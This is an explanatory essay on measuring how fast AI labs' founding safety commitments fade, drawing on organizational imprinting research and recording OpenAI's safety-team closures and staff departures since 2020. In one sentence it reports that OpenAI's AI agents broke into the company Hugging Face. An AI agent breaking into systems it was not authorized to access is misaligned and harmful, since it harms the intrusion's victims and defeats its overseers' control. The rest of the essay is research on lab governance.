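# Estimating how fast AI labs lose their founding commitment to safety, from team closures and staff departures

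## What an organizational imprint is and why its fading matters

An organizational imprint is a feature that an organization takes on from its surroundings during a formative period and keeps after those surroundings change. Sociologists and management scholars use this process, called imprinting, to explain why so many organizations still reflect the era in which they were founded.

The idea applies to AI because some frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began with a public commitment to making advanced AI safe, including OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Since 2020, many of the people hired to act on that commitment have left, and the labs have closed several safety teams. The best-known is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company closed it in May 2024. Some observers take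 these losses as a sign that a young institution's founding character fades quickly. If so, it should be possible to estimate roughly how quickly.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "imprint" comes from biology. A newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first suitable moving thing it sees, even a person, and keeps following it. Organization theorists borrowed the ideas that the attachment forms during a short period and that it lasts. *Imprinting*, an entry in an encyclopedia of strategic management, traces the borrowing to 1965, when the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe asked in *Social Structure and Organizations* how the stable features of a society (its laws, groups, institutions and population) shape the organizations inside it.

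He argued, roughly, that the kinds of organization people can invent at a given time depend on the social arrangements available to them. When a new kind becomes possible and suits some purpose, people found many organizations of that kind, and their basic structure then tends to persist. A later reprint, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), gives the example of urban construction. Its specialized craftsmen, subcontractors, craft unions and contracts with the customer took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. They needed dense settlement, enforceable contracts and workers free to change jobs, which farming societies mostly lacked. The form survived the arrival of factories, partly because it fits the problems of building and partly because of tradition and vested interest.

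The difference between those two reasons for survival matters for AI labs. A form that pays for itself needs no defenders, but one that costs money probably needs people with a stake in keeping it. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go hand in hand, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which suggests they don't see safety as purely a cost. But to the extent that safety work slows a product down or uses up computing power, its survival depends on somebody inside the company fighting for it.

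Stinchcombe was also writing about whole industries and their structure, not about the values of one company. The step down to a single organization is clearer in Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik's *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory* (2013), a review that applies the concept to everything from industries to individual careers. Their definition has three parts:

- There is a sensitive period, a short stretch in which the organization is unusually open to outside influence.
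- During that period the organization takes on features that reflect its environment.
- Those features persist even though the environment later changes a good deal.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A company that follows a fashion and drops it when the fashion passes never had an imprint in this sense. Keeping its principles when nothing pushes it to abandon them is weak evidence of one. A research lab with no products and patient donors can easily put safety first. Observers can tell whether it took on an imprint only once it has customers, rivals and investors.

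In Marquis and Tilcsik's account, an imprint may fade, persist or grow stronger. Founding is the most obvious sensitive period, but a later upheaval can open another, and a new imprint then forms over the old one without necessarily erasing it.

OpenAI may have gone through such a second period in 2019, when the non-profit created a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure let it raise the money while serving its mission. This transition gave it a new set of outsiders to satisfy. If the founding commitment weakened afterwards, it may have worn away gradually, or a newer imprint may have covered it all at once. The idea of a "rate" of decay fits gradual weakening better.

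### What OpenAI and Anthropic committed to

OpenAI's founding announcement mentioned safety but did not emphasize it. In December 2015, founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the full text the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely", and it is unclear when or why it was removed. Brockman and Sutskever gave more space to independence from investors, open publication, and the hope of growing an institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Safety was therefore one of several parts of OpenAI's founding character.

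The commitment became much more definite in 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles that would guide its mission. That mission concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. It was also concerned that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions. It therefore made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

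All of this concerns catastrophic risk from future systems and barely mentions the present-day harms of AI products. The same document also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A reader who thinks the race eroded the company's caution can therefore trace the race back to the founding documents.

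OpenAI published revised principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. In the new document, *Our principles*, OpenAI lists adaptability as a principle and promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

US tax filings also record OpenAI's wording year by year, because the form for non-profits asks for a short description of the organization's mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, put the filings in order. From 2016 OpenAI said it wanted to help the world "build safe AI technology". In 2021 it made developing and deploying safe AI its own responsibility. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to its sentence about benefiting humanity. In the filing for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence that doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI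 changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts she prints have it only for 2022 and 2023. She quotes OpenAI as saying that the words changed to serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, counters that it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

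Both may be right. It would be odd to conclude from one added adverb that OpenAI cared more about safety in 2022 than in 2021, and some of the same caution should apply to the deletion, though deleting every mention is a bigger edit than adding one word. The theme also remains in the company's public writing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, describes human control as part of the company's core belief. Imprint decay therefore has to mean that the founding commitment weakens over time in what the organization does. Changes in its wording or staff are at most evidence of that.

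Anthropic put safety closer to the centre from the start. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine more OpenAI employees joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). This is a case of imprint transfer, in which people who leave one organization carry its founding commitments into another. In announcing its first large funding round, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and described a programme to make large models more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback.

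Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation says the company's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions replace that improvement with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as giving the board legal latitude, which allows the board to put safety first but doesn't require it to. The trust itself, which can choose some of the directors, is Anthropic's attempt to make the board more likely to do so.

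Anthropic explained its reasons more fully in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding. It argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety research needed an institution that could build such models and still prioritize safety. Anthropic was concerned about present-day faults such as bias and unreliability, but it worried mainly about catastrophe, whether from systems that pursue dangerous goals or from innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings. Because this account dates from 2023, it is somewhat weaker evidence of what the founders thought in 2021 than the announcement from that year.

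### What a safety team does

Safety staff are employees whose main job is to reduce harm from the lab's AI. Anthropic's 2023 essay divides the research part of that job into two kinds, both distinct from capabilities research, which makes models better at any task.

One kind of safety research develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, while Constitutional AI has the model criticize its own answers using a written list of principles. The other kind checks whether this training has worked. Researchers attack a model to find its failures (red-teaming) or try to reconstruct from the network's internals how it arrives at an answer (mechanistic interpretability). Anthropic compares the two kinds to a blue team and a red team, the defenders and attackers in a security exercise.

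KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes three people from OpenAI teams that work on safety and on making models follow human intentions and values. Two of them had helped investigate how the company's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer.

People in the field disagree about what counts as safety research. For example, they still argue over whether training on human feedback does, since it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use and so more commercially valuable. Anthropic thinks it was safety research. Someone who disagrees will count fewer safety staff at every lab.

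### Why the speed matters

Longtermism is the view that the lives of people in the far future matter a great deal morally, and that some things done now can affect them. On that view, a young institution looks like an excellent place to intervene. While a lab has a few dozen staff, a donor, an adviser or an early employee may be able to get a clause into its charter or a like-minded colleague onto its board, which is far harder once it has thousands of staff and investors expecting a return. But this kind of influence is worth more the longer it lasts, and some of it is worth nothing unless it lasts until a particular moment. OpenAI's promise to stop competing, for example, has no effect until some other project is close to AGI. If the company stops taking the promise seriously before then, the effort that went into writing it achieved little, at least by that route. Anyone deciding whether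 to spend money or a career on shaping a young lab therefore needs a rough idea of how fast its commitments will fade, such as whether they halve in strength every two years or every forty.

Staff departures and team closures seem to offer one, by way of an inference with four steps:

1. A commitment to safety was part of the imprint that the lab took on when it was young.
2. Safety staff and safety teams carry that commitment.
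3. The lab is losing those staff and closing those teams.
4. So the imprint is decaying, and the speed of the losses indicates the speed of the decay.

Researchers can't observe a company's commitment to safety directly, but they can count resignations and team closures, date them and calculate a rate. This approach is appealing because it turns a vague worry about a company's character into something like a measurement.

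The argument depends mostly on what it means for safety staff to "carry" the commitment. They may keep it alive by doing the work, arguing for it in meetings, and having a stake in it, much as the craft unions had a stake in the old way of building. In that case, departures cause the decay. Or safety staff may only be sensitive to the commitment and leave once they see the company's priorities shift, which would make departures a symptom of decay that had already begun. A wave of resignations in 2024 would point to a weakening after 2024 on the first reading and before 2024 on the second.

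## Define the decay to be measured and the events that count

A count of resignations measures the fading of a lab's commitment to safety only indirectly, whether the resignations cause the fading or result from it. A lab's staff, its teams and its behaviour when safety conflicts with its other goals can all change at very different speeds.

### Four measures of decay

A lab whose commitment to safety weakens can lose safety staff and named safety teams, devote a smaller share of its resources to safety, and give safety less weight in its decisions.

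For staff, the measure is the share of people doing safety work at the lab on a chosen date who have stopped doing it there by a later date. It excludes new hires because it tracks how long the original group lasts. A lab can therefore lose all its original safety staff while its total safety staff grows.

Named teams are easier to follow, since companies usually announce new ones and journalists usually notice when they disappear. But a lab may have had only four or five such teams in total, so one closure moves the figure by a fifth or a quarter, and a reorganization that changes little except team names can look like a collapse.

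Safety's share of resources means its part of the workforce, payroll or computing power. This share can fall through dilution alone. If a lab hires a thousand engineers and no safety staff, safety's share of the workforce shrinks without any departures.

The weight of safety in decisions is how often a safety concern changes what the lab does, for example by delaying a launch or stopping a training run, and how much the lab gives up as a result. This comes closest to imprint decay, but it is the hardest of the four to observe because outsiders seldom hear about the products a lab held back.

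An invented lab, Kestrel, shows how much these measures can diverge. Three years after its founding it has 200 employees, including 20 safety staff in two teams. All 20 work on catastrophic risks, and they use 10% of the lab's computing power. Kestrel also has a rule that no model goes on sale until it has passed a test for dangerous capabilities, and only the board can grant an exception.

Suppose all twenty leave over the next five years. Some are tired, some start companies, and a few follow a friend to a university. Kestrel also merges both teams into a larger research department. But the people who left trained their successors, who still get 10% of the computing power, and the board has never granted an exception. In the fourth year, Kestrel delays a release for three months because of a failed test and loses customers to a rival. Someone counting departures or team closures would conclude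 that Kestrel had lost its founding commitment, but it is about as strong as ever.

Now suppose nobody leaves, perhaps because their shares are worth too much. Both teams keep their names and their pages on the website. Kestrel grows to 2,000 employees, so the same twenty people fall from 10% of the workforce to 1%, and their share of computing power falls by the same proportion. To save time, executives move the test to the week after launch and treat its results as advice. Kestrel has lost its commitment to safety, but there has been no resignation for a journalist to report.

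| Measure | Year 3 | Year 8, if everyone leaves | Year 8, if everyone stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety staff still doing safety work there | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Named safety teams | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety's share of computing power | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Models that must pass the test before sale | All | All | None |

Both histories are extreme. In practice, people who care about safety will often leave a company that has stopped caring about it, so staff losses and lost commitment are probably correlated to some degree. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly for AI labs, but researchers have studied something similar in other young companies.

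### Do people leave when the founding model changes?

The most useful evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used the project's data to test whether employees leave when a company abandons the model it began with.

"Model" here means the founder's idea of how the firm should employ people, which is narrower than a mission. Baron and colleagues broke it down into three questions. The first is whether employees are tied to the firm by a family feeling, interesting work or money. The second is whether the firm chooses them for their present skills, their long-term potential or their fit with the culture. The third is whether it controls their work through peer pressure, professional standards, formal procedures or direct supervision.

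Founders mostly used five of the 36 possible combinations. In the "star" model, which resembles a university department, the firm picks elite people for their potential, gives them hard problems and trusts their professional judgement. In the "commitment" model, the firm runs more like a family. The other common types were engineering, bureaucracy and autocracy.

The researchers interviewed founders and current chief executives, mostly in 1994 and 1995, when the typical firm was about six years old. They measured how far each firm had moved from its founding model by coding the answers and counting the questions, from none to three, on which the founder's and chief executive's answers differed. Of the 173 firms in the project, 101 also supplied usable figures for annual staff turnover, which gave 327 observations between 1991 and 1995, each covering one firm in one year.

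On average, a firm lost about 13% of its staff each year. At that rate, 57% of an original group would remain after four years and 43% after six. Turnover was higher the more elements of the model had changed. The simplest version of the analysis implies turnover of about 7% a year where the founder and chief executive agreed on every element and about 21% where they agreed on none. Baron and colleagues report a gap of only 3.92 percentage points, but their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the effect of the change without first adding the equation's constant. The effect remained after they controlled for the firm's size, age, industry and venture capital history.

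Replacing the chief executive had much less effect on turnover. Turnover was higher in years when the top job changed hands, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employment model had also changed. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) similarly argue in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that a new employment model destabilizes a young company more than an outside chief executive does. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), summarizing that research, reported that a new leader alone did not significantly raise a firm's chance of failing.

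The firms didn't report which employees had left, but they did report how long their current staff had been there. For each element of the model that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about five percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower, after allowing for recent turnover. Baron and colleagues infer that those who left were mainly disenchanted long-serving employees. The data fit less well with another explanation they considered, that new recruits join because of a reputation the firm no longer deserves and soon quit. The researchers call this part of the work exploratory.

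This gives some support to the idea that safety departures are a symptom of a changed company. If long-serving employees leave when a company abandons its founding model, we would roughly expect a wave of departures among a lab's early safety staff after its priorities shift. But the study examines turnover after a change, and anyone who starts with the departures has to infer the change from the turnover.

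That is much harder, because many other things affect turnover. On a rough calculation from the published figures, the number of changed elements accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in turnover across firms and years. Older firms also lost a lot of people, as did firms that had always been autocratic. A single company with 21% turnover may well not have changed its model.

Baron and colleagues also did not know when a firm had changed its model, only that it had done so by the time of the interview, so in principle the firm could have changed its model because people were leaving. They think this unlikely, partly because their interviewees often described changes of culture as divisive and never described one as a response to turnover. They still call their findings only suggestive.

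The bigger difficulty for AI labs is that a lab's employment model can change without its commitment to safety changing. A lab that begins like a university department and grows to several thousand people will almost certainly acquire managers, approval procedures and job grades. Michael Hannan, one of the three researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company scales up, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. In the turnover data, too, dropping a star or commitment model seems to have been especially disruptive, though only a handful of firms did it. Researchers could therefore leave a fast-growing lab in large numbers because they dislike working there, while its safety rules stay the same.

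A record of departures should include how long each person had been at the lab. If most of those who left had joined less than a year earlier, a poor fit is a more natural explanation than disenchantment. If most had been there since the founding era, a change in the company becomes more plausible, though that change may not have involved safety.

### Founding features that outlast people

An earlier paper from the same project gives a reason to expect some founding features to last even when leaders' views change. *Building the iron cage* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 1999) examined how much management and administration young firms built up relative to their size. Firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model later built up more than similar firms whose founders had a "commitment" model, but the current chief executive's model did not predict the amount. Firms with proportionally more women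 in their first year also became less bureaucratic than comparable firms.

The result also helps address the worry that founders, recalling their original ideas years later, may have adjusted them to match how things turned out. If they had, the current chief executive's ideas should predict the current structure at least as well as the founder's did. An AI lab may likewise stay shaped by its founders' outlook, at least for a while, under a leader who no longer shares it. Departures that correctly signal a change in the leadership's views could then come well before any change in what the lab does.

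In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) studied a social venture (a business set up for a social purpose) whose founders left soon after starting it. They used ethnography, which means observing people at work closely over a long period. The founders' imprint survived because the remaining members reinforced it from below, but its form and purpose changed over time. The venture also took on new features after the founding period, through processes that De Cuyper and colleagues call imprint reforming and imprint coupling. The result was a "sedimented" imprint, with later layers on top of the original one.

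This is only one organization, but it suggests two ways of misreading an AI lab. One is to treat the exit of famous founders as the end of their commitment, when junior staff may be keeping it going. The other is to assume that a commitment still serves the same purpose because it survives in a policy, team or slogan. A safety policy that once stopped releases might survive word for word as something to show customers. Of the four measures, only the weight of safety in decisions would detect that change.

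The German optics firm Zeiss provides a much longer test. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, followed two of its habits from 1846 to 1990, using several hundred documents from company archives. The founder, Carl Zeiss, insisted on very high precision in manufacturing and wanted to design microscopes by calculation when other lens makers worked by trial and error. Ernst Abbe, a physicist who joined him in 1866, worked out the necessary theory by 1872.

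Becker finds that the two men made these habits last in four ways. They built them into early decisions about jobs, departments, hiring and products, such as creating separate offices for calculation and technical drawing. They taught them to employees in person, and Abbe questioned one new colleague for two hours a day over two years about everything he had done. Later managers copied Abbe's example. Abbe also wrote rules. In 1891 he transferred the firm to a foundation, whose 122-paragraph statutes required a scientific expert on the management board and barred the firm from unrelated lines of business.

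The Second World War then led to something close to an experiment by splitting the company in two. In 1945 the US Army moved 77 of the most important staff from Jena, which was about to come under Soviet control, to the American zone, where they started a second Zeiss firm. The company's patent documents and technical drawings disappeared. In 1948 the East German authorities took over the Jena firm and suspended Abbe's statutes. Even so, managers on both sides set up calculation, development and measurement units along the old lines. Becker cites earlier research showing that the two firms were still patenting in much the same fields four decades after the split, with a correlation of 0.93 across technology classes.

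The Jena firm had lost its most valuable people and the legal force of its founding rules, but it kept the founders' approach, presumably because so many of the remaining staff had learned it. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a firm's founding imprint leaves with its people. It also suggests asking, when a lab is losing safety staff, whether those who left had trained anyone and had built their way of working into procedures that others follow.

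Zeiss shows that such persistence is possible, but the firm is probably not typical, since Becker picked it because its persistence was extreme. Precision was expensive (Abbe's father-in-law wrote in 1878 that the firm had to pay much higher wages than other optical workshops), but it also sold microscopes, so it probably needed fewer defenders than a safety commitment that slows a lab down.

### Rules for counting people

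If turnover is such an indirect sign, counting it consistently matters even more. The Stanford researchers faced a similar problem with their interviews, because many founders' answers didn't fit neatly into any category. Two senior members of the team coded every interview separately and then compared results. They had also agreed in advance on a default code for each question, which they used unless the interviewee clearly ranked something else higher. A count of departures from AI labs needs the same precautions, because people use the phrase "safety researcher" loosely.

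The count should begin with a roster of safety staff on a date before the departures of interest. A list of people who left isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many stayed, and news reports don't cover people who stay. Company web pages, author lists on papers and professional profiles can supply most of the names, though probably not all of them.

Someone belongs on the roster if safety was their main job on that date, regardless of their opinions. An engineer who trained larger models for four years and resigned with an open letter about catastrophe does not count as safety staff, nor does a board member who voted for caution. The coder should also record whether each person worked on present-day harms, catastrophic risks or both, because a lab could easily expand one kind of work while cutting the other.

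It will remain unclear whether some jobs count as safety work, such as training models on human feedback or guarding a lab's models against theft. The simplest solution is to keep a narrow roster that excludes these jobs and a wide one that includes them, and to report both.

A person leaves the group when they stop doing safety work at the lab, for example by resigning or moving to one of its product teams. Outsiders can easily miss internal moves, so coders should look up everyone on the roster at regular intervals instead of waiting for announcements.

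Dismissals count as losses because the person is gone either way, but they need a separate code from resignations because they reflect the lab's view of the employee rather than the employee's view of the lab. A dismissal can also result from a strong founding commitment. In about 1885, Carl Zeiss inspected some microscope stands that one of his workers had made, smashed them one after another with a hammer, and told the man that they were finished with each other. Similarly, a lab that dismisses someone for hiding a failed safety test is upholding its founding commitment, while one that dismisses someone for reporting the failure is undermining it. Where the lab and the employee give different reasons, the coder should record both.

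When someone moves to another lab, the data should record which one. The eleven or more people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic were an ordinary loss for OpenAI, but for the industry as a whole they were at least partly a case of imprint transfer. A sensible rule is to count every such move as a loss in figures about a single lab, and also to mark it as a possible transfer if the person does safety work at the new lab. A move to work on making models more capable counts only as a loss.

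### Rules for teams and dates

A safety team closes when it stops existing as a separate unit, whether its members leave the company or move elsewhere within it. A coder can reasonably count a unit as existing if it has a head, members who spend most of their time on its work, and a purpose of its own.

A team that changes its name but keeps its purpose and at least half of its members should count as the same team. If the lab folds a team into another unit, that is a closure, but the coder should mark a merger with another safety team separately from a break-up across product groups, because the merger may change nothing except the team's name. A team may also keep its name and staff while its purpose changes, as when a team set up to study catastrophic risks comes to spend its days filtering abusive messages. The coder should record this as a change of purpose, with a date, and not as a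 closure.

Sometimes former employees say that a team has closed and the lab says it hasn't, as with OpenAI's Preparedness team. The coder should apply the same test (head, members, purpose) to any evidence about the months after the alleged closure. If that doesn't settle the matter, the coder should record the event as disputed and report the final estimate both with and without it.

The starting date can matter as much as the events. Suppose a lab opens in 2015, hires a researcher in 2021, puts her on a new safety team in 2023, and closes the team in 2024, and she then resigns. One could correctly say that the founding commitment held for nine years, that the employee stayed for three, or that the team lasted for one. But it would be a mistake to calculate a rate from the team's one year and apply it to the founding commitment.

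The starting point should depend on what the coder is timing. For a person, it is when they begin safety work at the lab. For a team, it is when the team is set up. For a commitment, it is when the lab adopts it, which may be later than the lab's founding. OpenAI was founded in 2015, but its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival dates from its 2018 Charter. That promise lasted about eight years, until the revised principles of April 2026.

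A company can have several plausible founding dates, and Baron and colleagues used the earliest of legal incorporation, the first hire and the start of normal business. They also telephoned some of their firms to ask how they calculated turnover. Most seemed to have used the fraction of staff present at the start of the year who had left by the end. That definition misses anyone who joins in March and quits in October. A lab that doubles in size every year could have many such people, so a comparison with other companies' turnover has to use the same definition for both.

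### One case, two codings

Rules like these remove a lot of disagreement, but not all of it. In a messier version of its history, Kestrel sets up a ten-person team called Long-Term Safety in January 2023 to work on catastrophic risks. In March 2025 the head of the team resigns and joins a rival's safety group, and two colleagues go with her. Kestrel dismisses a fourth member for showing an internal document to a journalist. It then announces that the remaining six will join the group that stops its chatbot from giving harmful answers, and that Long-Term Safety will continue as a "virtual team" with a mailing list and a monthly meeting.

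Two coders separately measure the loss of staff who work on catastrophic risks. Both conclude that the team closed after 26 months, regardless of what Kestrel calls it, because it has no head and no members who spend most of their time on its work. They also agree about the four people who left, and both mark the three who joined the rival as a possible imprint transfer.

The two coders disagree about the other six. One of the six tells a reporter that they still spend "about half" of their time on their old projects. The new group was set up to work on present-day harms, so the first coder decides that catastrophic risk is no longer anybody's main job. The second decides that the six are doing the same research as before in a different group. The first therefore counts ten out of ten lost at Kestrel in 26 months, and the second counts four.

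Neither has made a mistake. A default code for doubtful cases would settle the argument, but the choice of default would determine the result. If doubtful cases count as "still there", a lab that is vague about what its staff now do will look more faithful to its commitment than one that is open about it. If they count as losses, every reorganization will look like a retreat. The honest course is to publish both counts, even when they differ as much as they do here, where one leaves nobody on the original team and the other leaves more than half of it still at work.

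## Record the team closures and departures at OpenAI

Since 2024 OpenAI has closed three named teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, and it denies reports that it closed a fourth. Individual departures go back to 2020. The company has usually said that a closed team's work would continue inside other teams, so a record of each closure also needs to cover who left, what they said about it, and who, if anyone, took over the work.

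### The group that founded Anthropic, 2020–21

The first big loss was the group that left to build Anthropic. Their reasons are still contested. In October 2024 the newsletter Obsolete repeated reports that they had first tried to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over safety concerns, but noted that Anthropic officially disputes this. There is less doubt that they put their work at the centre of the new company.

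OpenAI also lost Paul Christiano, its head of alignment research, in the same period. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.) He ran that research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on training models with human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. His exit counts as imprint transfer only if one includes organizations that don't build frontier models.

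From at least 2019, departing OpenAI employees could keep the equity they had already earned, often most of their pay, only if they signed a lifetime agreement not to criticize the company. Obsolete reports that this became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told the journalist Kelsey Piper about it. A polite farewell or silence from before that date is therefore weak evidence that someone left satisfied.

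### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on catastrophic risk, and gave it less than four years to find out how to make AI systems safe when they are much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a long-time safety researcher.

Four months later the non-profit's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, then reversed himself under heavy pressure as more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Altman got his job back within days. Obsolete reports that Sutskever never went back to the office.

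In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and criticized the company in posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes those posts. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point, and that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". He also complained that OpenAI was giving safety research too little computing power (it had promised his team 20%).

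OpenAI didn't deny that the team was gone. It told reporters that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research groups, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer answer on behalf of himself and Altman, claiming that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

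The timing affects whether departures look like a cause of decay or only a sign of it. If the reorganization began weeks earlier, OpenAI was already dissolving the team before Leike resigned in public, though possibly because it knew that he and Sutskever were leaving. Leike dated the decline to "the past years", so it probably began before the team existed, or at least in its first months. On his account, then, safety was already losing priority at OpenAI when the company launched its most ambitious safety team, even though a count of teams in the summer of 2023 would have shown an improvement.

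Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. John Schulman, another co-founder, led alignment work at OpenAI until August 2024, when he also joined Anthropic. Six months later he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. A coder who had marked Schulman as a possible imprint transfer in August would have had to revisit the entry by February.

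OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after Leike left. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) describes it as a new team with the old one's charge, to be led by Altman. That description seems inexact. The committee advised the board on major safety and security decisions, and its members had other full-time work, so it couldn't replace a research group, and perhaps nobody meant it to. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, became its chair.

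More people left over the summer, and by August the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16, by Fortune's count. That month, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) told California's governor and legislative leaders that its signatories had joined the company "because we wanted to ensure the safety" of its systems. This is a small piece of direct evidence that at least some of the people leaving had come for the founding commitment and not simply for a job, which the whole estimate assumes.

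### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Miles Brundage left on friendlier terms. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist on its policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for "AGI readiness". He used the term to mean, roughly, being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely. The work covered catastrophic risk and wider effects on society, including the economy.

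He said he was leaving because he would have more influence as an independent researcher and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also felt he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. OpenAI offered to support his new work. In his goodbye message, he urged colleagues to keep speaking up and said one person could have a very large impact at the company.

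Obsolete is suspicious of how politely Brundage left. Its argument is hard to test but worth considering for every polite departure. If a safety researcher concludes that the company isn't listening, saying so publicly puts pressure on it but also puts off the next careful person who might have taken the job. If the leadership can still change its mind, losing that person could do more harm than the criticism does good, so a disappointed researcher might reasonably leave quietly. The newsletter admits that Brundage may simply have had few complaints. He had been among the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

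OpenAI disbanded his team when he left. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the rest were spread among other teams. Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a group that was then a month old.

In 2019, Brundage had said that the creation of OpenAI's profit-making arm no longer worried him much, because the company had taken many steps to protect its mission and dozens of his colleagues cared about it as much as he did. Their commitment mattered, he said, because "ultimately this is a matter of culture". OpenAI had about 770 employees when the board fired Altman in November 2023 and about 1,700 when Brundage left, so most employees had been there for less than a year. This dilution would have weakened his reassurance even if none of those dozens of colleagues had resigned.

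The newsletter Obsolete looked up four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that, of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI at the time (with perhaps some double counting), five remained. One of the papers, on the policy implications of the GPT-2 language model, had seven authors, including Sutskever, both Amodeis, Brundage and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Only Alec Radford was still at OpenAI. These counts don't measure departures of safety staff specifically, because the sample consists of people who happened to write with Brundage, including Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who were lead authors on GPT-2's technical paper. Obsolete also notes that five years is a very long time for a startup.

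### Preparedness loses two heads, 2024–25

The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team was changing during the same period. OpenAI created the team in late 2023 to measure whether its models could cause catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting on their own in dangerous ways. The team followed the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI tracks these risks and protects against them.

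Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while a younger colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, ran the team day to day.

In April 2025 Candela revealed on LinkedIn that he had left the post three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications, because he missed hands-on work. His account doesn't suggest a quarrel. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had worked closely on the new version of the framework, which the company published the day after his announcement. Both men count as losses from OpenAI's safety staff, although neither had left the company.

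The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees decided whether a model needed more safeguards, and its leadership would rotate each year. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years.

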